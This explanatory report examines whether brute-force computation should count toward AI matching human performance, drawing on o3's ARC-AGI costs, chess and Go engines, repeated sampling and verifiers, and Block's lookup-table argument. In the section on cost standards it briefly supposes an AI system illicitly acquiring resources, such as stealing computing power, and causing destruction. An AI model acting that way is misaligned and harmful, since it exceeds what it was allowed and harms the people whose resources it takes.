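# Whether brute-force computation should count when AI is said to match human performance

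## What human performance milestones and brute force mean

A human performance milestone is a stated level of human achievement, on one or more tasks, that people treat as an event when an AI system matches it. Examples include defeating a world chess champion and scoring as well as an average adult on a reasoning test. Forecasters try to predict when these events will happen, and companies announce them when they do. Often the machine succeeds in a way no person could, by trying millions of possibilities or running on hardware that costs far more than anyone's wage. This is usually called brute force. It is not settled whether such a result should count as matching people, partly because "matching" and "brute force" each have several meanings.

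In December 2024, OpenAI let outside testers try its new model o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported a score of 87.5% in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a little above the 85% it required for its grand prize. Bennett and Perrier (2025) gave the score as 85% in *AI reaches human-level performance on general intelligence test* and called it on par with the average human score. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, each puzzle had cost about $4,560, while the organisers had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

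Whether o3 matched human ability depends on whether cost counts. Its run showed that a machine could solve most of these puzzles, but that it was much too early to stop paying people to solve them. ARC Prize said in its post that o3 was arguably approaching human-level performance on the puzzles but was not yet economical.

### Baselines and computation

A claim that AI is "human-level" requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specified group of people under specified conditions. The choice of group can make the baseline much easier or harder to match. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These people get the same instructions, answer format and external tools as the machine, and the machine's score is the share of them it outperforms.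 A system above the median on every faculty matches at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost anyone in it.

Those matched conditions do not include a resource budget. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure response speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware and networks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a theoretical definition, partly because the phrase comes with no fixed resource budget, and also because it comes with no agreed set of tasks or group of people. That objection is fair when the phrase is used alone, but it is weaker against a milestone that specifies all three, which can support a narrower claim. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recommends reading parity in one domain only as evidence of a specialised competence under well-defined conditions.

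A machine's main resource is computation, which is used in two stages. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, separates training, in which a system learns patterns from data, from inference, in which the trained system performs tasks. Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to build a model, while inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it works on a problem. Both are usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the rate per second.

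How much of the training bill belongs to any one answer depends on how many answers there are. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, write the total cost of a system with n uses as

$$C + \sum_{j=1}^{n} C^j$$

where C is the one-off cost of building it and C^j is the cost of the j-th use. Divide by n, and the share of C in each use shrinks as n grows. A hypothetical model that cost $100 million to build adds ten cents to each answer if it gives a billion answers, and a million dollars to each if it gives a hundred. (The $5 fee for a person's work on a puzzle likewise leaves out what somebody once spent on that person's schooling.)

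A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right, such as a proof checker for mathematics or a test suite for software. A machine that can produce a thousand candidate answers still has to submit one, and a reliable verifier makes that choice easy.

### Five things people call brute force

In the strict sense, brute force means reaching a result mainly by trying very many possibilities. People also use the phrase loosely for anything that took far more computation than a person could manage. At least five practices are called brute force, and they are less alike than you might expect from the shared name.

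Exhaustive enumeration is the simplest form of brute force. Someone who has forgotten the code of a three-digit lock can try all 1,000 combinations, with the lock serving as the verifier. At two seconds a try, this takes about half an hour. Six digits would take 23 days without sleep, so people enumerate only when there are few possibilities. Computers can enumerate far more. According to ARC Prize, basic enumeration had scored up to 50% on ARC-AGI years before o3.

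A search guided by learned judgement still explores many possibilities, but the machine has learned which ones are worth examining. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading professionals at the board game Go, combined a search through possible moves with neural networks that proposed moves and evaluated positions. Human players also look ahead from candidate moves, but they consider only a handful of moves and examine far fewer positions. ARC Prize suspected that o3 also worked this way, searching through possible chains of reasoning with another model as the judge, though it labelled this speculation. A model acting as judge can make mistakes, especially on problems unlike those it learned from, so it is not a full verifier.

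In sampling with selection, the operator runs the same model on the same problem many times and keeps one answer, such as the most common one or one that a verifier accepts. Each sample usually starts from nothing, whereas a person who writes several drafts and keeps the best draws on the earlier drafts when writing later ones. A closer human counterpart would be many people working alone, with an editor who chooses among their answers.

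Very long reasoning means that the model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. This clearly resembles human thinking. Burnell and colleagues include the generation of internal thoughts in their list of human cognitive abilities and call conscious thought critical for human problem solving. Long reasoning is easy to confuse with sampling because both use many tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. ARC Prize's figures for o3 make it possible to tell them apart. The cheaper run used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles with 6 samples each, and the expensive run used 5.7 billion, also on 100 puzzles, with 1,024 samples each. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the expensive run made about 170 times as many tries, with reasoning of about the same length on average.

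Longer reasoning does not reliably improve results, either. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) covers the versions OpenAI released to the public. It found that o3's high setting consistently used more tokens than its medium setting to reach the same answers, and that the answers that took longest were more often wrong. Hard puzzles probably explain much of the second pattern, since they take longer and the model gets them wrong more often.

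The last kind of brute force is a very large training run, which happens before anyone sets the problem. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. The loose human counterparts are schooling and practice. This kind of brute force cannot be assumed to replace the others. GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model from 2024 without o3's way of reasoning, scored 5% on ARC-AGI, where enumeration had reached up to 50%.

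People do some version of all five, though they enumerate only in small spaces. But nobody can make 1,024 separate attempts at a puzzle in about 14 minutes, as o3 did. A critic who says that a machine "only used brute force" may be objecting to the procedure, which people also follow, or to how much of it the machine did. These two objections need different evidence.

### Any cost and human cost

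A decade before o3, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguished two meanings of "human-level AI" that treat cost differently. Its *Human-Level AI* (2014) describes an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. On one common usage, this AI is human-level because it can do what a person does, at whatever cost and speed. On another, it is not, because human-level AI has to be able to replace a person, which means being as cheap as one and usable in the same situations. This report calls these the any-cost standard and the human-cost standard.

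Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued that people often picture human-level AI as a single event because they lack separate concepts for matching humans at any cost and matching them at human cost. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that a machine meeting the any-cost standard could plausibly exist years before one meeting the human-cost standard, and that its arrival should arguably be much less exciting economically. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found the same problem in forecasts of automation, where it is hard to tell whether the forecaster means automation at a reasonable cost or "full automation at whatever cost". They noted that the estimated probability for a given task might change completely depending on which is meant.

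If a machine costs R times as much as a person and its cost falls by a factor f each year, the two will cost the same after ln R / ln f years, assuming wages stay constant. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. They also cite measurements in which the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell thirteenfold a year on average. For a machine that costs a thousand times as much as a person, the first rate gives about five years and the second a little under three. These rates are averages, and the price of a particular task can fall much faster or more slowly.

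AI Impacts was wary of putting a number on the delay. It observed that few applications at the time cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggested a short wait. But it added that an early human-level system might be a few orders of magnitude more expensive and much slower. That caution was sensible, since o3's expensive run cost about 900 times what a person was paid for the same puzzle.

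Neither standard is correct in general, because they serve different purposes. According to AI Impacts, the any-cost standard is the one that matters for how people will respond to human-level AI, and for whether such a system would use illicit means to acquire resources and cause destruction. The human-cost standard matters for whether AI will replace people in the labour market, whether the economy will grow very fast, and whether legitimate AI development will speed up into an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems. AI Impacts gives no argument for placing illicit acquisition on the any-cost side, but a simple one is that a system that steals its computing power does not pay the market price, so a high price is less of a barrier to it than to an ordinary business.

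Definitions of human-level performance can also leave open how good the work must be. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse but very cheap haircuts. If these machines count as human-level, it is hard to say how much worse the haircuts could get and still count, but if they don't, machines could replace everyone without ever reaching human level. Surveys of AI researchers have used a stricter wording that requires machines to do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers. It is also unclear whether a system counts if nobody can buy it. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested in December, and that the public version did not come with the same level of computation per problem.

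### Why parity is never an even match

A system that met the human-cost standard on every task would be more capable than a person, because skills improve at different speeds. By the time its weakest skill reached human level, the others would be well past it. Grace's example is arithmetic, at which any human-level AI built in 2015 would have been far better than people from the start. Our World in Data likewise concludes that even the first human-level AI would be quite superhuman in many ways.

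AI Impacts considered defining parity as an average, with the machine's strengths making up for its gaps, but thought this hard to do in a meaningful way. A microscope is already superhuman in the sense that a company may pay more for it than for an employee, but being worth as much as a person to a buyer does not give a machine the traits that make human-level AI interesting, such as agency or the capacity to put people out of work. Requiring every skill, however, can make the milestone come late. AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may start to come true before any system technically qualifies.

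Uneven abilities are also part of why brute force works. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a system's strengths compensate for profound weaknesses. A machine that is poor at judging which ideas are promising, but can easily produce a thousand and has a verifier to check them, may get the same score as a person who needed only three, even though their abilities differ.

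The same goes for resources. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list eight that an AI system may draw on, among them data, computation, human labour and time, and in the simplest case they write the value of a system to a particular user as

$$U = B(\psi) - \sum_x C_x(r_x)$$

where B(ψ) is the benefit of performance ψ and C_x is what the user loses by spending an amount r_x of resource x. Two users with different cost functions can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, and neither is making a mistake. If one system scores higher and the other costs less, often the most anyone can say without naming a user is that they suit different needs. Put a person in place of one of the systems and the reasoning still holds.

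People's and machines' use of time, practice, attempts, money and energy can be compared to some extent. These resources do not increase in proportion to one another. For example, o3's expensive run used about 170 times as many samples per puzzle as the cheaper one but took only about ten times as long. Practice is harder to compare because OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, in addition to its other training data. ARC Prize put the energy a person uses at "mere cents" a puzzle but gave no corresponding figure for o3.

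## How more computation produces a higher score

A computer can turn extra computation into a better score in two main ways. It can look further into the consequences of each option before choosing one, as chess programs do, or it can make many attempts at a problem and submit one of them, as o3 did with the ARC puzzles. Researchers have measured how much each method improves scores as computation increases. Both methods need a way to tell good options from bad ones, which more hardware does not automatically provide.

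### Searching a game tree

A traditional chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then its own answers to those replies, and so on, forming a branching tree. Most branches are too long to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and gives each position there a numerical score. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the chess engine Stockfish calculated this score by adding up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. After scoring the positions, the program works back up the tree, assuming that it will pick the highest score at its own turns and the opponent will pick the lowest, a method called minimax.

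Searching deeper helps because the scores given to positions are crude. A program that looks one move ahead and counts material will take a defended pawn with its queen, since that wins a pawn. If it looks one move further, its search includes the reply that captures the queen.

But the computation required grows rapidly with search depth. If there are 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 900 sequences of two moves, 729 million of six and about 590 trillion of ten. A machine that examines 200 million positions a second gets through the six-move sequences in under four seconds and needs 34 days for the ten-move ones.

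The program can skip much of this work without any risk of missing the best move. Suppose it has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead whatever the opponent does. It turns to move B, and the first reply it examines captures its queen for nothing. It can ignore the other replies to B, because B is already worse than A. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, can at best cut the 729 million six-move sequences to about 54,000, which lets the program search roughly twice as deep for the same work. But it only works that well if the program tries the best moves first, so even a program that relies on search gains a lot from good guesses about where to start.

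IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a program of this type running on special hardware. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) put its speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two. Deep Blue searched a hundred million times as fast and won the six-game match by a single point, which gives some idea of how much search it takes to match a champion's judgement.

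### Judgement in place of search

DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, likewise used a neural network instead of handmade scoring to evaluate moves and positions. The program simulates many lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much, then chooses its move based on how often it visited each one. It started with no chess knowledge beyond the rules and learned to evaluate moves and positions by playing against itself.

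AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish, in 2017, ended with 28 wins, no losses and 72 draws. According to the chess news site chess24, critics objected that the conditions had crippled Stockfish by giving it little memory and a fixed minute per move, which stopped it from managing its own time. A 2018 rematch largely answered these objections. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and that Stockfish ran on as many processor cores as were used in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

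It did so while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. When the researchers gave it a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so that it examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions, it still won the match. A chart in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's public summary, puts a human grandmaster at hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero at tens of thousands and the best traditional engines at tens of millions. (Schaeffer's two positions a second would give 360 in three minutes, so the two human figures roughly agree.)

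Running a large neural network takes far more arithmetic than adding up a list of weighted features, so examining a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish does not mean that AlphaZero needed a thousandth of the computation. Both programs had 44 ordinary processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs. Training the network also took a lot of computation. For about nine hours of chess training, DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the practice games. That is 45,000 chip-hours, enough to run AlphaZero's side of more than 3,000 full-length match games.

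Learned judgement can replace a very large amount of search, but the learning itself takes computation beforehand. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to write successful scoring rules for Go by hand, so programs had to learn them from game records or self-play.

### An exchange rate between training and search

Researchers can measure how much search a given amount of training replaces, at least in a small game. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex works on a board of any size, so Jones could make the game harder without changing its rules. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots along the way. Snapshots played 1,024 games per pairing, and the best ones also played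 a program that plays small boards perfectly.

When Hex agents played better than random but short of perfectly, an agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of its games. Jones noticed that a simpler contest gives the same odds. Each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws holds two-thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. Perhaps each Hex agent in effect has a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, and the agent with the better strategy wins. Jones called the similarity serendipity on the evidence so far, which seems right, since many other mechanisms could produce the same ratio.

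Jones then varied how many positions an agent searched during play, from 1 to 512. For every tenfold increase in training compute, an agent needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until it was searching a single position. This surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training. Jones's explanation was that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

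Whether it is more efficient to use computation for training or for search depends on how often the system will play. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of computation and search takes 15 units a game. If training took 10,000 units instead and reduced the search needed to 1 unit a game, the system would use less computation overall after about 640 games. A developer who only wants to win one famous match should therefore rely heavily on search, while one who wants to sell the system should train it more.

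These were small models on small boards, so the figure of fifteen may not carry over to other settings. The general pattern has held in a few other places. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work by Neumann and Gros that found similar returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. For language models, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fits a single formula to model size, the amount of training data and the number of samples drawn per problem. Its results favour overtraining, which means giving a model more data than would be best if only training compute counted, because a smaller model trained for longer uses less compute for each later sample.

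### Trying many times

A language model usually has some randomness in how it picks each word, so it can give a different answer each time it attempts a problem. Suppose it has a probability p of solving a particular problem on one attempt, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.6% with six attempts (the number in o3's cheaper run) and 63% with a thousand.

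| Chance of success per attempt | 6 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.1% | 1% |

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) had AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming competitions, write up to a million programs for each problem. To keep the programs varied, they asked for half in Python and half in C++ and gave the model randomly chosen hints about the problem's topic and difficulty. In ten simulated contests on the site Codeforces, AlphaCode's average ranking was in the top 54.3% of participants, slightly below the middle.

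The strongest version of the system solved 21.0% of one set of problems with 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with 1,000,000. Sampling a thousand times as much added about 13 percentage points. Larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in samples, so improving the model could greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

Two years later, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested the same idea on five sets of mathematics and programming tasks, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. To estimate it for k attempts, they drew a larger number N, counted the C correct ones, and worked out the chance that k attempts picked at random from the N would include a correct one:

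$$1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in published software, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. More attempts do not always cost more. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

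The 56% is much lower than the formula would give if every fault were equally easy to fix. If each fault had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 20 attempts would fix 97% of them and 250 would fix practically all. But the model could fix some faults nearly every time and others almost never, and repetition only helps with those in between. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, in general, putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper limit on coverage. If the success rates follow a beta distribution, a common way to model such a spread, the share of unsolved problems shrinks as a power of the number of attempts, much more slowly than the exponential decline in the formula.

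### Picking the right answer

To turn coverage into a score, a system must select a correct attempt, since a random pick from a thousand attempts is no better than a single attempt. With a reliable verifier, any gain in coverage becomes a gain in the score. AlphaCode had a weaker verifier because programming contest problems come with only a few example tests. Those tests removed about 99% of its programs, which could still leave tens of thousands. The system then ran the remaining programs on inputs generated by another model and grouped those that gave the same outputs. It submitted at most ten programs, starting with one from the largest group. Li and colleagues suggest that this worked because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct programs tend to behave alike.

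In majority voting, the system makes many attempts and submits the most common answer. Choosing an answer this way takes little computation and often works, but it depends on the correct answer being more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. With a thousand attempts, the right answer is almost certain to appear, but its chance of winning the vote is below one in a thousand. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that in such cases the chance that the vote is right approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

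The third option is a learned judge, a model trained to score answers. Brown and colleagues tested voting, a learned judge and a combination of the two on MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, using the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The methods failed to select a correct answer for most of the problems where the model had produced one.

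Learned judges can choose among a model's answers more accurately than voting. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports results on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. When the model's 32 attempts included both right and wrong answers, voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time and a learned judge did so 3.1% of the time. The same judge made little difference on school mathematics problems, because voting was already nearly perfect when most of the attempts were right.

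In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), which covers workflow planning, the judge did not help. It could overrule only close votes, and it corrected 38 wrong decisions but made 39 right ones wrong. A judge seems most useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as in Countdown, where checking takes only a little arithmetic.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

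Even automatic tests can accept a wrong answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines this problem for unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs, and for language models used as judges. The arithmetic is harsh for weak models. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, and the system keeps trying until the verifier accepts something. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is

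$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

This comes to 99% if p is 0.5 and f is 1%, but only about 9% if p is 0.001 and f is still 1%. The number of attempts does not appear in the expression, so making more attempts cannot improve the result. A verifier that is good enough for a strong model can therefore be nearly useless for a weak one that relies on many attempts.

Real test suites have often been worse than this. Li and colleagues found that in earlier sets of programming problems, between 30% and 60% of the solutions that passed all the tests were wrong. They added tests to their own set, which brought this down to 4%. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program, so a system with 250 attempts had more chances to pass by luck. Their results were similar when they left those problems out. Tests can also reject correct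 programs. In Li and colleagues' set, 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues checked had solutions listed as correct that failed the tests.

Adding tests does not always prevent a wrong choice, since the same misunderstanding can affect both the answer and the test. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies programming tasks that contain a false premise. Another model writes the tests used to choose among 64 candidate programs. If those tests are based on the same premise, they favour programs that share the mistake, and adding more of them helped only a little.

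The same thing happens with voting. Every attempt comes from the same model, with the same systematic errors, so a thousand attempts are much less informative than answers from a thousand people with different educations. Bay and Yearick found that the winning answer usually stops changing within a few dozen attempts, after which further attempts mostly increase the system's confidence in it.

They also adapt a formula from survey statistics, where people in one household tend to give similar answers. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same problem, then for measuring a model's average accuracy, n attempts are worth only

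$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand attempts are worth about ten. Almost all of this correlation came from some problems being harder than others. Once the problem was fixed, the attempts were close to independent, so an evaluator who wants a more accurate score should generally add problems rather than attempts.

### When the odds are too small

If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any k. All eight models in the Pythia family, an older set of open language models, failed every problem in the programming set that Brown and colleagues used, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too little code in training. Gemma-2B, another small model, solved 0.02% of the same set with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. The results with one attempt were almost identical, so it took a very large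 number of attempts to show that Gemma-2B had a little ability and the Pythia models had none that was detectable.

Large problems are hard for a similar reason. *Learning to Play* gives the number of possible chess positions as 10^47 and the number in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as 10^71. Deep Blue would need about 10^31 years to visit every chess position once, while the universe is about 10^10 years old. A computer a million times faster would still need 10^25 years. Any system that plays well must therefore ignore almost all of the possibilities, and it needs some basis for deciding which ones to ignore.

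Good judgement slows the growth in computation but does not stop it. In Jones's experiment, adding one row and one column to the Hex board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. Going from a 3×3 board to a 9×9 board therefore takes over 100,000 times as much computation, although the board has only nine times as many cells.

### Spending that reveals ability and spending that replaces it

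A model that writes a working program once in a thousand attempts is far more selective than random typing, though a critic might call it guessing. A keyboard has about 95 printable characters, so the chance of typing one particular 100-character program at random is about one in 10^198. The model has already ruled out almost everything that could be typed, and it had this ability before the repeated attempts revealed it.

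There is good reason not to trust scores from small token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual practice of testing models on such budgets to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and expert knowledge. On the five main benchmarks, they allowed between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. They also let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

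Scores on several of the benchmarks, including the hard mathematics set FrontierMath, kept rising well past the compute budgets that evaluators normally use, though gains on others were weaker. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate progress between generations. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the exact curve for that benchmark is weak evidence, but the general pattern appeared across different kinds of task.

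Part of the improvement, however, came from feedback outside the models. In one version of the experiment, the software reported whether each submitted answer was right. In the other, it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. The feedback helped most on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. A programmer with a good test suite gets this kind of feedback at work, but a doctor or a historian usually has nobody to check several hundred attempts at an answer.

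One way to find out what a score measures when it took a large amount of computation is to remove the verifier that identifies correct answers. Suppose a person solves a problem half the time and a machine solves it once in a thousand attempts. With a thousand attempts and a reliable verifier, the machine succeeds 63% of the time and appears slightly better than the person. If its answer is instead picked at random from those attempts, it succeeds 0.1% of the time, while the person still succeeds half the time. The machine has some ability of its own, but it relies on the verifier for most of what the person does by judgement.

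Whether that matters depends on whether the verifier will be available when people use the system. If the task is to prove theorems in a formal language, the proof checker is always available, and the 63% fairly represents what the machine can do with that much computation. If the task is to advise a patient, a score that relied on an answer key is weak evidence of the quality of the advice. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores as a curve against the computation used, together with the rules on feedback and resubmission. A claim of human parity needs the same details. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could be said to solve 98% of those MATH problems if someone who already knows the answers can choose among its attempts, or 41% if not.

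## Arguments about whether the method matters

People who agree on every fact about how a machine got its score can still disagree about whether it has matched human ability, often because they are answering different questions. Some want to know whether the machine can do the task, some whether it will be able to do other tasks, and some whether it is intelligent. The machine's method bears on each question differently.

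Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov started an argument that mixed three questions, which were whether the machine could play chess, whether it could do anything else, and whether it was intelligent. The year before, the computer scientist Drew McDermott had told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best human players. After the match, McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, noted that many people were rushing to explain that the machine was not actually intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI. IBM claimed on its web pages that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, which Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, called inaccurate and ultimately harmful to the field. Deep Blue could clearly play chess, and it could not do much else because its engineers had built it for chess alone. The result of a chess match can't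 settle whether to call it intelligent.

### Judging by results alone

Alan Turing wanted to avoid arguing about words like "intelligent" and "think", so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game, now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if the judge often guesses wrong. The judge sees only the replies, so the test takes no account of how the machine produces them.

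Turing considered the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail the test for that reason. He called the objection strong but said it need not trouble us if a machine could pass anyway. The test can therefore provide evidence that a machine thinks, but little evidence that it does not.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, breaks the reasoning behind the test into two premises: a machine that passes produces sensible replies to what people say to it, and anything that produces sensible replies is intelligent. Whether people accept the second premise depends on what they think intelligence is. According to Shieber, some think it is like a cold, which someone can fake by coughing and staying in bed, because a cold is the germ and not the symptoms. Others think it is like fluency in Italian, which nobody can fake by speaking perfect Italian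 for an hour, because anyone who speaks it that well is fluent.

Most human performance milestones are about abilities like fluency, which consist of performing well. A program that beats the world champion under match rules plays chess well. Performance under the stated conditions is therefore enough to show whether a machine can do a task, and there is no hidden underlying cause to look for.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this approach to AI progress as a whole in *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their first principle is to define progress by capabilities, not processes, so a system does not have to think like a person or be conscious to count. They grade systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. Deep Blue and AlphaGo get the same grade, even though Deep Blue relied far more on search. The scheme grades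 narrow and general systems separately, so a chess machine does not count as general intelligence. A general system has to do well on a wide range of tasks, including learning new ones. This tests directly whether a system can do other tasks, but no set of tests can cover every task.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The best-known argument against judging intelligence by results comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he imagined programmers with unlimited time who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, then keep the ones in which the second speaker always makes sense. A very simple machine stores the conversations they keep. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. Each time the judge replies, the machine does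 the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far, until the hour is up.

Block's imagined machine, nicknamed Blockhead, would have a sensible reply to anything the judge might type. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because it only matches and copies, and any wit in its replies came from the programmers. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies as well as on whether they are sensible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present Blockhead as a decisive objection to the test.

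Block supports the conclusion with a story about chess. A man plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are really playing each other. Anyone watching would think he was a genius until they found out how he did it. The story shows that people already consider method when they judge one another.

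Block claims only that some methods are too simple to count, not that a machine must think as people do. He imagines that we meet Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and that psychologists then discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. He says it would be chauvinism to conclude from this that they are not intelligent. He thinks the methods he excludes lack a "richness" of information processing, but admits that he cannot say exactly what that richness consists of.

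McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the almost universal assumption that a table-lookup program is obviously unintelligent. If scientists one day wrote a program that models a human mind, an engineer could run it in advance on every possible input and store the results in a table, much as programmers sometimes precompute values to save time. Automatic rules could do this without anybody writing the replies. McDermott argues that if you would credit the original program with mental states, you should also credit the table with them, because it is an optimised version of the same program.

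One possible answer is that the thinking happened while the engineer was filling in the table, and that reading out an entry later involves no more thought than playing a recording. But Block's argument depends on it being obvious that no intelligence was ever involved, and this answer makes that much less obvious.

Block objects to calling his machine intelligent, but he accepts that it would hold a sensible conversation for an hour. Even if his objection is right, the machine would meet any milestone that required such a conversation and set no limit on the resources used.

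### How large the table would be

Block's machine would be enormous. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. That is fair in an argument about a definition, but someone assessing a milestone is judging a real machine, which must have produced its answers with real hardware.

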